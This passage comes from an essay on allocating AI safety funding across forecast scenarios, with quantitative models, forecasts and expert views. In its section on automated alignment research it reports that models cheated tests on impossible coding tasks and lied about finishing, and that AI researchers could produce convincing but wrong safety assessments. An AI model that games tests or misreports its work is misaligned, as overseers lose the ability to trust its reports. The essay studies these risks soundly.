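| 20% | 1 | 20% | 0.69 | 0 |

Two well-informed funders could easily put the probability of the surprise at 5% and 30%, which would lead one to give dedicated work nothing and the other to give it the whole grant. η is just as important. With a 20% chance of the surprise and no transfer, dedicated work has the advantage only if η is above about 0.63.

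GiveWell's figure may be a poor guide to alignment research, because researchers can't absorb large sums by doing more of the same, as charities that hand out bed nets can. But nobody has a reliable figure for alignment research. In comments on *Against much financial risk tolerance*, a Coefficient Giving researcher disputed the essay's suggestion that philanthropic returns diminish faster than logarithmically, partly on the grounds that a funder can spread money over many smaller causes.

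If researchers have worked on a problem for years without solving it, its difficulty must lie in the upper part of the range, so Cotton-Barratt's formula gives each further unit of work a somewhat better chance of success. Suppose each scenario has one such problem, which would take between 1 and 10,000 units of work to solve, and neither has been solved. The advantage of dedicated work then falls from 2.25 to about 1.5, because 90 units of failed work rule out more of the range than 10 do.

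This model can help a funder find out which disagreements matter, but it can't give them a precise budget. For example, a funder who thinks 40% of main-line work will transfer doesn't need to settle whether the surprise has a probability of 10% or 30%, because dedicated work is the worse use of money in either case.

### Whether to leave the middle empty

Suppose the main line has a probability of 0.7, a middle scenario with AI moderately similar to today's has 0.2, and a radical surprise has 0.1. If the field is starting from nothing, returns are logarithmic and work on one scenario doesn't help with the others, the best division gives each scenario a share of the money equal to its probability. The middle scenario, which a strict barbell neglects, then gets twice as much as the radical surprise.

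When returns are concave, mixtures are generally better than extremes. *Concave and convex altruism* points out that a funder facing two causes with identical concave returns always does better by giving equally to both than by giving more to one. A barbell funder, who skips the middle, gives up the easiest results there to pay for harder ones at the extremes.

It might still be right to spend nothing on the middle scenario if research on both ends were also useful there. If a quarter of all such research were, the middle would already have more than its 20% share, and the next unit of funding would do more good at the ends. But middle research should also transfer to the ends, since it has something in common with each. In this example, it is worth funding again if more than an eighth of it is useful at each end. A strict barbell therefore makes sense only if research transfers mostly from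 the ends to the middle, which seems unlikely.

Thresholds can also justify spending nothing on scenarios between the main line and radical surprises. If useful work on them required a laboratory that the funder couldn't afford, a small grant would be wasted. The same would be true of an expensive project on the main line or for a radical surprise, so the marginal-value rule gives no general reason to avoid the middle, and a funder has to look at the costs of particular projects.

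### When donors want their own gift to matter

Many donors mind if their own grant achieves nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor called Mustafa, who has $1,000 and is considering two health charities. Mustafa thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Giving to both might lower the chance that the whole gift does no good from 50% to 25%, but less money would go to the charity that Mustafa thinks is slightly better.

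This is caution about Mustafa's own contribution, and it can conflict with wanting the world to be better. The table below adapts an example from Greaves and colleagues in which a coin toss determines how good the world will be.

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Grant A | 20 | 10 |
| Grant B | 10 | 22 |

On a fair coin flip, grant A leaves the world at 20 on heads and 10 on tails, while grant B leaves it at 10 on heads and 22 on tails. B is better for the world because it has the same chance of 10 and replaces the 20 with a 22. In decision theory, B stochastically dominates A, meaning that it has at least as good a chance of reaching any given level and a better chance of reaching some. But a donor who dislikes wasted gifts may still choose A, because A always adds 10 while B adds nothing on heads.

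Dedicated alignment work is often like grant B. It may do nothing if AI develops as expected, but it helps in a world that would otherwise be badly prepared. A donor who wants to be fairly sure of making a difference will tend to underfund this work.

Such donors can also do worse as a group when each of them plays safe. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, two donors can each save two lives for certain while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that causes no harm and saves either four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. The donors therefore save four lives in total whether both gamble or both play safe, but if both play safe they also cause the harm twice. Alignment donors face a similar choice when one project would work only on language models and another only on whatever replaces them.

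*Better difference-making views* proposes versions of this attitude that avoid some of these problems, for instance by no longer using inaction as the baseline. These versions are improvements, but donors have less reason to protect their own records as their preferences more closely follow what is good for the world.

Wanting to avoid the worst outcomes for the world is a different attitude, as Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* explains. If the only possible outcomes are survival and extinction, it changes nothing, because even the most cautious person should want the highest probability of survival. It matters when some outcomes fall between the two. In Buchak's theory, a cautious person may give better outcomes less weight than their probability, for example by counting an 80% chance of doing better as 64%. If a surprise would leave the world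 worse off without causing extinction, the weights in the two-scenario example would then be 0.64 and 0.36, and the next dedicated unit would be worth about five times as much as the next main-line unit. Buchak adds that a cautious donor may have reason to fund whatever everyone else neglects, to hedge for the whole group.

Snowden rejects this sort of caution when a donor is choosing for other people. Even donors who accept it may still have to follow expected value. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that if people are uncertain enough about everything else that affects how good the world will be, the option with the highest expected value often stochastically dominates the alternatives.

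### Unknown probabilities and regret

People who are averse to ambiguity prefer bets with known odds. Suppose a donor knows only that the surprise in the two-scenario example has a probability between 5% and 35%. A dedicated unit is then worth between 0.005 and 0.035, and a main-line unit between 0.0072 and 0.0106. A donor who judges each gift by its own worst case will prefer the main line, because 0.0072 is more than 0.005.

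Dividing the gift is even better by this standard. Buchak shows that splitting reduces ambiguity when the two probabilities limit each other, as they do here because they add up to 1. A donor who puts 90% of a small gift into the main line and 10% into dedicated work gets a value of 0.01 per unit whatever the two probabilities are. But the field already divides its money this way, so the donor's gift does not correct the neglect of the surprise scenario.

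A donor who looks at the worst case for the world reaches the opposite conclusion. The world is less prepared for the surprise, so the worst case is a 35% chance of the surprise. At that probability, a dedicated unit is worth nearly five times as much as a main-line unit. So ambiguity aversion alone doesn't favour either kind of research.

The economist Charles Manski recommends the minimax-regret rule as another way to choose without probabilities. A planner following this rule compares each choice with what would have been best in hindsight, and picks the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives the example of a fatal disease with two treatments, only one of which works. A health agency that doesn't know which one works can be certain that half the population will live if it gives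 each treatment to half.

If the familiar option is worth W and the new one is worth something between L and U, the planner should put this share into the new one:

(U − W) / (U − L)

Suppose a main-line unit is worth 1 and a dedicated unit is worth anything from 0 to 4. Dedicated work then gets 75% of the money. If somebody persuades the funder that a dedicated unit might be worth 100, the share rises to 99%, however unlikely that value is. A rule that ignores probabilities is badly suited to long shots, because their supporters can always raise the share by describing a larger success.

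Manski's planner also revises the shares as results come in. In one example, a school district starts by giving 32.5% of its pupils an extra programme and, after four years of good results, gives it to all of them. Research on a kind of AI that doesn't yet exist will produce much less feedback. Manski also warns that diversification can fail when everyone shares the same outcome, as with climate policy. A badly aligned superintelligence would likewise endanger everyone, unlike a disease that half the patients can survive.

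*Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a theorem by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal that when ambiguity is very large, an investor who plans for the worst case should divide money equally among the N options. According to the essay, this holds only if the options are about equally ambiguous, which seems untrue of language-model tests and agent theory. The split also depends on how the funder counts the options. Agent theory gets half the money if it counts as one option alongside the main line of research, and 90% if it counts as nine.

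### Parts of a plan and uncorrelated bets

A donor with a linear goal may also divide money because projects affect each other. Buchak, following Snowden, gives the example of one charity that helps diagnose a disease and another that helps cure it. Alignment may likewise need several parts at once. Suppose safety requires both a training method that gives AI the right goals and tests that catch any failures. If the method has an 80% chance of being ready in time and the tests have an independent 20% chance, the chance that both will be ready is 16%. Raising the tests' chance by 10 percentage points would add 8 points to the chance of having both, while raising the method's by the same amount would add only 2.

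This is a good reason to fund the weakest part of a plan, if money can improve it. If no amount of money would make the tests ready, spending on either part achieves little. The same reasoning also applies within a single scenario, so a funder who follows it could support several kinds of main-line work and nothing for surprises.

In 2026, as more money became available for AI safety, some people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, argued that funders should worry less about wasting grants and more about missing whole categories of work. They wanted a portfolio of uncorrelated bets from people with different worldviews and ideas about what counts as knowledge. Their examples ranged from citizens' assemblies to mindfulness training for safety researchers.

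Low correlation between projects has no value in itself for a donor whose goal is linear in their total effect, because when effects add up, the average total is the same whether or not the projects tend to succeed together. Low correlation also doesn't show that a project is worth funding, since a project that is certain to fail is uncorrelated with every other project.

Correlation between projects matters when they are substitutes, meaning that a second success would add little to the first. Suppose an approach to alignment has a 25% chance of being workable, and any competent team has an 80% chance of success if it is. One team then has a 20% chance of success. Adding a second team on the same approach raises the chance of at least one success only to 24%, because if the first team fails, the approach is probably unworkable. An unrelated project with a 5% chance of success would add just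 as much. This is another form of diminishing returns, and a real argument for funding unusual work. A funder still has to judge whether an unusual project has a 5% chance of success or a 0.05% chance, and its unfamiliarity is not evidence for either.

When every part of a plan must work, low correlation between the parts is a disadvantage. Two necessary parts with a 50% chance each will both succeed 25% of the time if they are independent, but 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. A funder building a complete safety plan should therefore prefer parts that rely on the same assumptions, and look for low correlation between rival plans instead.

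## Models of when to spend, and the case of abrupt takeoff

The calculations so far treat all of a field's work as if it happened at once, but funders also choose when to spend. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argued that most technical work on AI should wait because people see distant dangers poorly. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

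Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course soon, and a person who trains early has more years to use the skills. Recruiting also compounds, and Ord guessed that one early hour spent on it might produce a hundred hours of work later. He therefore recommended setting the field's course and helping it grow first, and leaving most direct research for later decades. The main exceptions were research that would show which problems to work on or make the field respectable enough to attract academics.

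Ord was less sure about what he called serial depth. Some research has to happen in stages, the way a skyscraper is built one storey at a time, so extra money at the end can't make up for a late start.

This advice depended on having plenty of time. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and the median for a group of leading AI researchers was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years for recruitment to produce results.

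### Early AI against late AI

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) asked what would follow if AI might come much sooner. Many people will be able to work on a danger that arrives in 50 years, but only people working now can prepare for one that arrives in five. If returns diminish, a unit of work on the early danger may do more good even though it is less likely.

The first of two models compares early AI, meaning roughly human-level AI within 20 years, with late AI, which arrives 20 to 70 years from now. For each of them, let p be its probability, n the relevance of work done today, and r all the work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. With logarithmic returns, the value of one more unit of work is proportional to p × n / r. Therefore

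value of early work ÷ value of late work = (p<sub>early</sub> / p<sub>late</sub>) × (n<sub>early</sub> / n<sub>late</sub>) × (r<sub>late</sub> / r<sub>early</sub>)

The last ratio is upside down because returns diminish.

The second model assumes that work attracts more work. If somebody raises the total amount of work on a problem by 1% today, the total stays 1% higher until the solution is needed. Under logarithmic returns that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls, so all that matters is how much work people have already done, h:

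value of early work ÷ value of late work = (p<sub>early</sub> / p<sub>late</sub>) × (h<sub>late</sub> / h<sub>early</sub>)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, early ÷ late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
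| Total work before the deadline, late ÷ early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, late ÷ early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a unit of work on early AI does about three times as much good as a unit of work on late AI. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay somewhere between them.

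The estimates are too few and too scattered to settle much. Eight people at one institute estimated the probabilities after a discussion, and there were only five estimates of each of the other ratios. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest figure for every ratio and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the answer. The firmest conclusion was that neither kind of work was likely to be better by several orders of magnitude, but Cotton-Barratt also took the models as weak evidence that the field should put more effort into early AI.

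Uncertainty about r also favours the scenario that might be neglected. The model uses the average of 1/r, which is higher than 1 divided by the average of r. If a problem is equally likely to receive 10 units of work or 1,000, the average is 505, but the next unit is worth as much as if the total were certain to be about 20, because most of its value comes from the case in which the problem receives only 10.

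Forecast timelines have shortened greatly since 2015. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord reports that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five within a five-year period. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world is now 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a century. Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035, so such a forecast puts the first ratio near 1. If nothing else had changed, the first model would now give about 15 and the growth model 3.

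But the other ratios have changed too, because most of the field now works on early AI. Ord thinks that people in the field already hedge strongly towards early AI and may even be betting on it, while governments do too little. The neglected scenarios today are more likely to be late AI built by other methods, or early AI that improves abruptly. The same formula can be applied to these scenarios with new numbers.

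The two dates may also call for different research. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a topic page on the EA Forum, gives the example of climate change: if it does great damage within ten years, the cause will probably be an unforeseen feedback effect, and slowly accumulating emissions will matter less. Cotton-Barratt likewise preferred separate efforts for early and late AI to a single strategy for both. One commenter on Ord's essay expects work aimed at early AI to transfer well if AI comes late, but less transfer in the other direction. If so, a funder who wrongly expects early AI loses less than one who wrongly expects late AI.

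Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also factors in how good the future will be if AI doesn't take control from humanity. Its authors estimate that this future would be about 30% to 50% better if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if it does so by 2027, mainly because a very early date makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They add that they could have reached the opposite result on a different day. They advise experienced researchers to focus on the earlier date but funders to focus nearer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2027.

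### When nobody can add work later

An abrupt takeoff is an extreme case of Cotton-Barratt's early danger. In a gradual takeoff, governments and companies notice the danger in advance and add to the work, perhaps with AI's help. An abrupt takeoff leaves little time for this, so the total amount of work, r, is little more than what people did beforehand.

The earlier example with two scenarios shows how much this matters. The main line had a probability of 0.8 and the surprise 0.2, and the calculation counted only past spending. Now suppose that the main line will have received 900 units of work by the time it needs a solution. If the surprise is an abrupt takeoff with no warning, dedicated work might reach only 20 units. With no transfer, the next dedicated unit is then worth

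(0.2 / 20) ÷ (0.8 / 900) ≈ 11

times as much as the next main-line unit. If the surprise is a paradigm change that researchers notice ten years ahead, dedicated work might reach 400 units, and the ratio falls to 0.56. The probability of the surprise is the same in both cases. A funder who expects a long warning can reasonably leave much of the dedicated work until later, when researchers will know more about the new kind of AI.

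The factor of 11 applies to a project whose results are as usable as those of other dedicated work. In an abrupt takeoff, a project has to produce something developers can apply within weeks, such as a tested method for monitoring a model or a plan for what to do when the model starts improving itself. If its results are a tenth as usable as average, its advantage falls from 11 to about 1.1. A half-finished theory of agents might be worth almost nothing. Forethought similarly argues that detailed plans for using existing techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon.

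A funder worried about an abrupt takeoff should want dedicated work that mainly produces finished tools and plans, while one worried about a slow paradigm change should want work that mainly lays foundations for others to build on. Research with many stages must start early because work started late can't replace it, but it is useless in an abrupt takeoff unless it is already complete.

Long projects can still be worth starting. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect and that there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. A five-year research programme would also lose about a fifth of its value on Ord's forecast. It would lose much more on the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, who gives a 63% chance that AI will be at least as good as top experts at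 nearly everything by the end of the next US presidential term. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because by then only the crudest responses may be left.

### How fast to spend a fortune

A donor who saves money can let it grow and spend it later with better information. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models the choice between spending now and saving. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people at most tasks. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and each year divides it between research, influence over AI developers, and saving. The funder tries to maximize the probability that AGI goes well, averaged over all the dates when it might arrive.

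Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases 35%. Actual spending was at most 3%. The 35% figure applies if safety is hard and the median date for AGI is 2030. If safety is equally hard but the median date is 2050, the figure is around 5%.

The difference comes from the shape of the model's success curve, on which more preparation helps little at first, then a great deal, then little again. Funders who are far from the steep part and expect AGI to be decades away should save until they can afford to reach it. If AGI is near, saving is rarely worthwhile. This model is also less favourable to small grants than the concave curves used earlier, because the first few units of research on a hard problem may hardly improve the odds.

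Cook and Corlouer also allow for a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can then spend quickly. Compared with having no alarm, the funder's objective was 36% higher if the funder could spend 10% of the money over six months, and 56% higher if it could spend 20% over a year. Money saved for an abrupt takeoff is therefore useful only if somebody recognises the alarm and researchers can spend it in time. Surprisingly, the chance of an alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand.

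The model assumes that research loses value over time, with a main estimate of 3% a year. Cook guessed that if AGI did not come until 2050, between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful. In the earlier example, dedicated work was the better use of the next unit only if transfer was below about 11%, and Cook's range includes values on both sides of that threshold. The model spreads the loss evenly over the years, but a paradigm change could destroy much of the value at once, which would be a stronger reason to keep some money unspent until the new method appeared.

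In one set of Cook and Corlouer's results, the heaviest effort should begin only after the most likely date for AGI. They explained that waiting makes sense while the movement is growing faster than the probability of AGI is falling. In the EA Forum discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a reader asked whether this result was absurd enough to discredit the model. The result is odd but can still be right, because most of the probability can lie after the most likely year. Kokotajlo's forecast, for example, peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance that AGI arrives by then.

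The model's inputs are a more serious weakness. There are about 40, and Cook admitted spending only about five minutes on some. More than half the wealth behind the funding estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after publication. Cook and Corlouer thought their biggest omission was research that other people would do anyway, which matters most when AGI is far off. Their case for faster spending is much stronger if AGI comes early. When the model assumed that safety was hard and the median date for AGI was 2050, the best schedule was less than 2% better than spending 4% a year.

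### Inside an 18-month takeoff

Computing power may matter more than grants once a takeoff has begun. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that at first devotes 50% of its computing power, or compute, to research that makes AI more capable, 5% to research that makes it safer, and 45% to serving customers. The takeoff starts when AI can automate coding and ends 18 months later, when it far exceeds the best human experts. The lab's total compute doubles every six months.

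Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, and the danger in any month is

danger with no safety knowledge × e<sup>−S</sup>

Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger in every later month. If H is the sum of the danger over the whole takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

Early safety work protects more because more of the danger is still to come. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the growth in capability. Knowledge that halved the danger would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 50% if it were available from the start, but only to about 58% if it arrived halfway through that growth.

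Gan then limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff. If the lab uses this allowance to keep safety at a constant 14.8% of compute, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. If the lab instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and lowers the share in steps, returning to 5% halfway through the growth in capability, the probability falls to 51%. When the initial probability of catastrophe is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

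All of these figures follow from assumed judgements about risk. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Gan chose 25% as a lower alternative. Gan also set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the 75% to 40%, based on one reading of another of the group's judgements. The main model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. In a variant where the danger continues, spending the same allowance at a constant rate leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

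The danger still to come is one reason for the advice to start with a large share. Another is Gan's assumption that progress in safety depends on the share of compute it gets, so a third of a small total produces as much progress as a third of a large one. Early safety work therefore takes little compute away from customers. If progress depended on the amount of compute instead, that advantage would shrink or disappear, although early knowledge would still protect more of what followed.

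The lab in Gan's model begins the takeoff with no safety knowledge, so the model doesn't directly measure the value of grants made beforehand, but a small extension can. The lab's ordinary safety work adds 0.086 to S each month, so about eight months of it would halve the danger. If earlier research gave the lab the equivalent of eight months' work on the first day, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 50%, slightly better than under the best schedule Gan found for customers to fund. If only 20% of the earlier research transferred to the new AI, the probability would fall only to 70%.

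### Leaving the work to AI researchers

Many people in the field hope that AI will do most alignment research by the time it matters. After a surprise, thousands of automated researchers might study the new system directly and do in weeks what human theorists could not do in years of guessing. This would make work done now on unexpected scenarios much less valuable.

How much automation reduces the value of early dedicated work depends on the chance that the AI researchers arrive in time. In the example of an abrupt takeoff, dedicated work reached 20 units. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI adds another 180 usable units before the danger arrives. The average of 1/r then falls by 45%, and the next dedicated unit is worth about 6 times as much as the next main-line unit, instead of 11 times. If the chance is 90%, the dedicated unit is still worth about twice as much. Automation would need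 to be nearly certain to remove the advantage in this example, because early work keeps its full value whenever automation fails.

The plan usually works in steps, with each generation of AI helping to show that the next is safe. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) note that each step must be small enough for the older AI to manage. An abrupt takeoff could make one step far too large. The paper also argues that, even without an abrupt takeoff, AIs doing alignment research could produce safety assessments that are convincing but badly wrong, without trying to deceive anyone.

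Their argument starts from tasks that people are bad at judging. Experts can check a proof or whether a program runs, but they find it much harder to judge what an honesty test on today's model implies about a stronger one. Training an AI on human approval of its answers teaches it to make the mistakes people don't notice. Later experiments usually expose such mistakes in other fields, but in alignment the first clear sign of one might be a dangerous AI that developers have already released.

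Combining evidence is a separate problem, because tests can share flaws. Suppose ten tests would each miss a dangerous AI 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a flaw that hides the danger, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. AI systems that do research and have the same training are especially likely to share flaws, and they can produce more studies than people could check for those flaws.

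Bowkis and colleagues report that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, and people can catch many such errors fairly easily. These figures are a reason to check research done by AI, though better training or oversight might still make it reliable.

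Automation may also speed up capabilities research before safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scores ten areas of research by how readily AI could accelerate them. The five areas of capabilities research average 6.45 out of 10, and the five areas of safety research average 5.21. Tests for dangerous capabilities score 5.93, while alignment theory scores lowest at 4.04, mainly because progress in it is hard to judge. If that ranking is right, a funder should leave more of the testing to future AI and pay people to work on theory now.

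The ranking is weak evidence, though. Its author spent about a week on it, chose the weights by judgement, and assumed that AI would remain worse at new ideas than at engineering. They also agreed with a commenter that the forecast would be much less relevant if the most capable AI came from another paradigm, which is one of the cases dedicated theory is meant for.

Automated research also needs time between the arrival of AI that can do the research and the arrival of AI that nobody can control, and a pause could provide that time. Bostrom (2026), in a working paper that considers the interests of people alive now, finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A likely pause makes it more valuable for a funder to save money and computing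 power, since both could be used to run AI researchers during the pause. If takeoff is abrupt and there is no pause, the funder might have no chance to use either.

Some dedicated work would become more useful if automation succeeded. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* recommends that people write detailed research proposals and build clearer tests of success now, so that AI needs to come up with fewer new ideas. A theorist who could not finish before a takeoff could still leave a precise statement of the problem and a way to recognise wrong answers.

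## Forecasts and expert judgement on how likely the surprises are

The examples so far mostly gave the surprise scenario a probability of 20%. How accurately funders need to know the real probability depends on the surprise. In the earlier example of an abrupt takeoff without warning, dedicated work reached 20 units and the main line 900. With logarithmic returns and no transfer, the next unit is better spent on dedicated work if the probability of the takeoff is above about 2%. For a paradigm change that researchers notice ten years ahead, with 400 units of dedicated work, the threshold is about 31%.

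### Abrupt takeoff

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI might speed up AI research. The takeoff begins with an "automated coder", AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. It ends with superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. He then adjusted the results for factors the model omits, such as AI speeding up chip production.

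| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| Longer, or never | 57% | 40% |

The pace of progress depends heavily on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the last, any number of doublings would fit within 20 months. If each takes 20% longer, the fifth alone takes about a year. When the model assumes that AI improves only at choosing and interpreting experiments, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, but successive doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations.

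Ege Erdil and colleagues, whose work Shah and colleagues review, looked for the same feedback in data on older kinds of software. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the AI's efficiency also doubles the research effort, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. For computer chess, which has the best data, the estimate was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. In four other areas the median estimate was above 1, but the data were too weak to rule out lower values. The calculation also ignores the computing power that experiments need, which makes an explosion look more likely than it is.

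Other experts have given probabilities for related events. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Shah and colleagues cite, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. Also in 2023, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave even odds that AI would make economic growth roughly ten times faster by the end of the century, but stressed their uncertainty. Such growth could also follow a gradual takeoff, so their figure does not directly estimate the chance of an abrupt one.

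*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. Four thought a takeoff lasting months or less was likely, and one thought it unlikely. Ajeya Cotra expected the takeoff to last between several months and a couple of years, while David Krueger thought less than one month was highly plausible.

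Lifland's 30% assumes that the automated coder has already arrived, so a funder can't use it directly in an allocation formula. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's colleague Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance that the automated coder will arrive by January 2030. Multiplying the two figures gives an 18% chance that a takeoff of less than a year will begin by then. The group's model links early automation with fast takeoff, which would raise the figure a little. But the update's forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would lower it.

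Even half of 18%, or 9%, is well above the 2% threshold. But if dedicated work is only a tenth as usable in a takeoff as the earlier example assumed, the threshold rises to about 18%. A funder would then learn more by checking whether a project's results could be ready to use than by refining the forecast.

The forecasts are also unstable. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model can move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether each doubling in the length of task that AI can complete gets easier or harder. The AI Futures Project's switch to this model had already made its forecast three to five years later, mainly because the project corrected how it modelled automation. Daniel Kokotajlo's median then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within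 three months, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The estimates of takeoff speed are even weaker. Until mid-2026, the forecasting model left out the time a lab needs to train new AI models with each improved method. Adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely. Kokotajlo trusts the forecasting model less on takeoff than on dates, and thinks disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than new data would.

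Tests of AI on research tasks give more direct evidence about one of the necessary abilities. In a 2024 test that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI agents did better than human experts on short research engineering tasks, but the experts gained more from extra time. From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that AI could complete alone with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months, so the experts' advantage on longer tasks has probably shrunk.

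The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions newer, preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement on tasks with checkable answers. AI may become good at choosing between experiments before it can invent new methods. If so, it could speed up AI research considerably while still depending on people for the main ideas.

### Paradigm change

Forecasters have published far fewer numerical estimates of how likely a paradigm change is. In the FAR AI interviews, seven people expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a language model with improvements, and four expected something quite different. The interviewer chose people partly for their range of opinions and did not raise every topic with everyone, so the split can't be used as a probability.

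Among the doubters, Adam Gleave thought language models might run out of training data before they reached human level. Daniel Filan recalled that after the success of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, many people expected the first general AI to resemble it. He thought people might be making the same mistake about language models. But two of the seven said researchers should concentrate on language models however likely a change was, because they can study these models now and can't study their successors.

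Krueger gave a 60–80% chance that human-level AI would consist mainly of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The other 20–40% covers only the most radical changes, since a system could use deep learning and still differ substantially from a language model. Krueger's chance of a paradigm change in the broader sense should therefore be higher than 20–40%, which would be close to the 31% threshold or above it.

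Sarma and colleagues' 2026 review describes a similar split between forecasters. One side expects more computing power and modest improvements to today's designs to be enough for general AI. The other side ranges from people who want better designs within deep learning to people who think deep learning has fundamental limits and expect general AI in the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, argues that language models cannot plan and have no model of how the world works. He has proposed systems that learn by observing the world instead of predicting text.

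Kokotajlo is unimpressed by such criticism because AI has overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. He takes two limits more seriously: today's models don't keep learning on the job as people do, and they need far more data than people do to learn the same thing. Even so, he thinks that scaled-up versions of current systems could automate nearly all AI research and that new paradigms would follow soon after.

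If Kokotajlo is right, the two surprises will tend to occur together. Suppose each has a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 51%, but if they always occur together, it is 30%. A funder who enters them in a formula as separate scenarios would count the overlap twice. The overlap also needs its own estimate of how well findings would transfer, since they could become obsolete when little time is left to replace them.

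Some sceptics think current systems can't invent their own successors. If they are right, a new paradigm would have to come from human researchers, probably with more warning. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that people still set the direction of frontier research and came up with its new hypotheses. That fits the sceptics' view, but people may not keep this role.

The historical record allows only a crude estimate. Scott Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017, which makes the transformer the only major new design in the 16 years after 2010. If such changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another within five years is about 27%. Google DeepMind defines the current paradigm more broadly, and by its definition the paradigm did not change in that period.

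### What Google DeepMind's plan assumes

An AI company has to choose a plan before forecasters agree. Shah and colleagues list five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's plan. The three most relevant here are that the current paradigm will continue, that progress will be roughly continuous, and that it is uncertain when highly capable AI will arrive.

They expect the paradigm to continue because gains in computing power, data and algorithms have driven progress so far, and these gains can plausibly continue until about 2030. They cite an estimate that a developer could by then train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. A rival method would also have to compete with the money and expertise already committed to this one, and they know of no mature alternative. They concede that rising costs give companies a reason to look for something cheaper.

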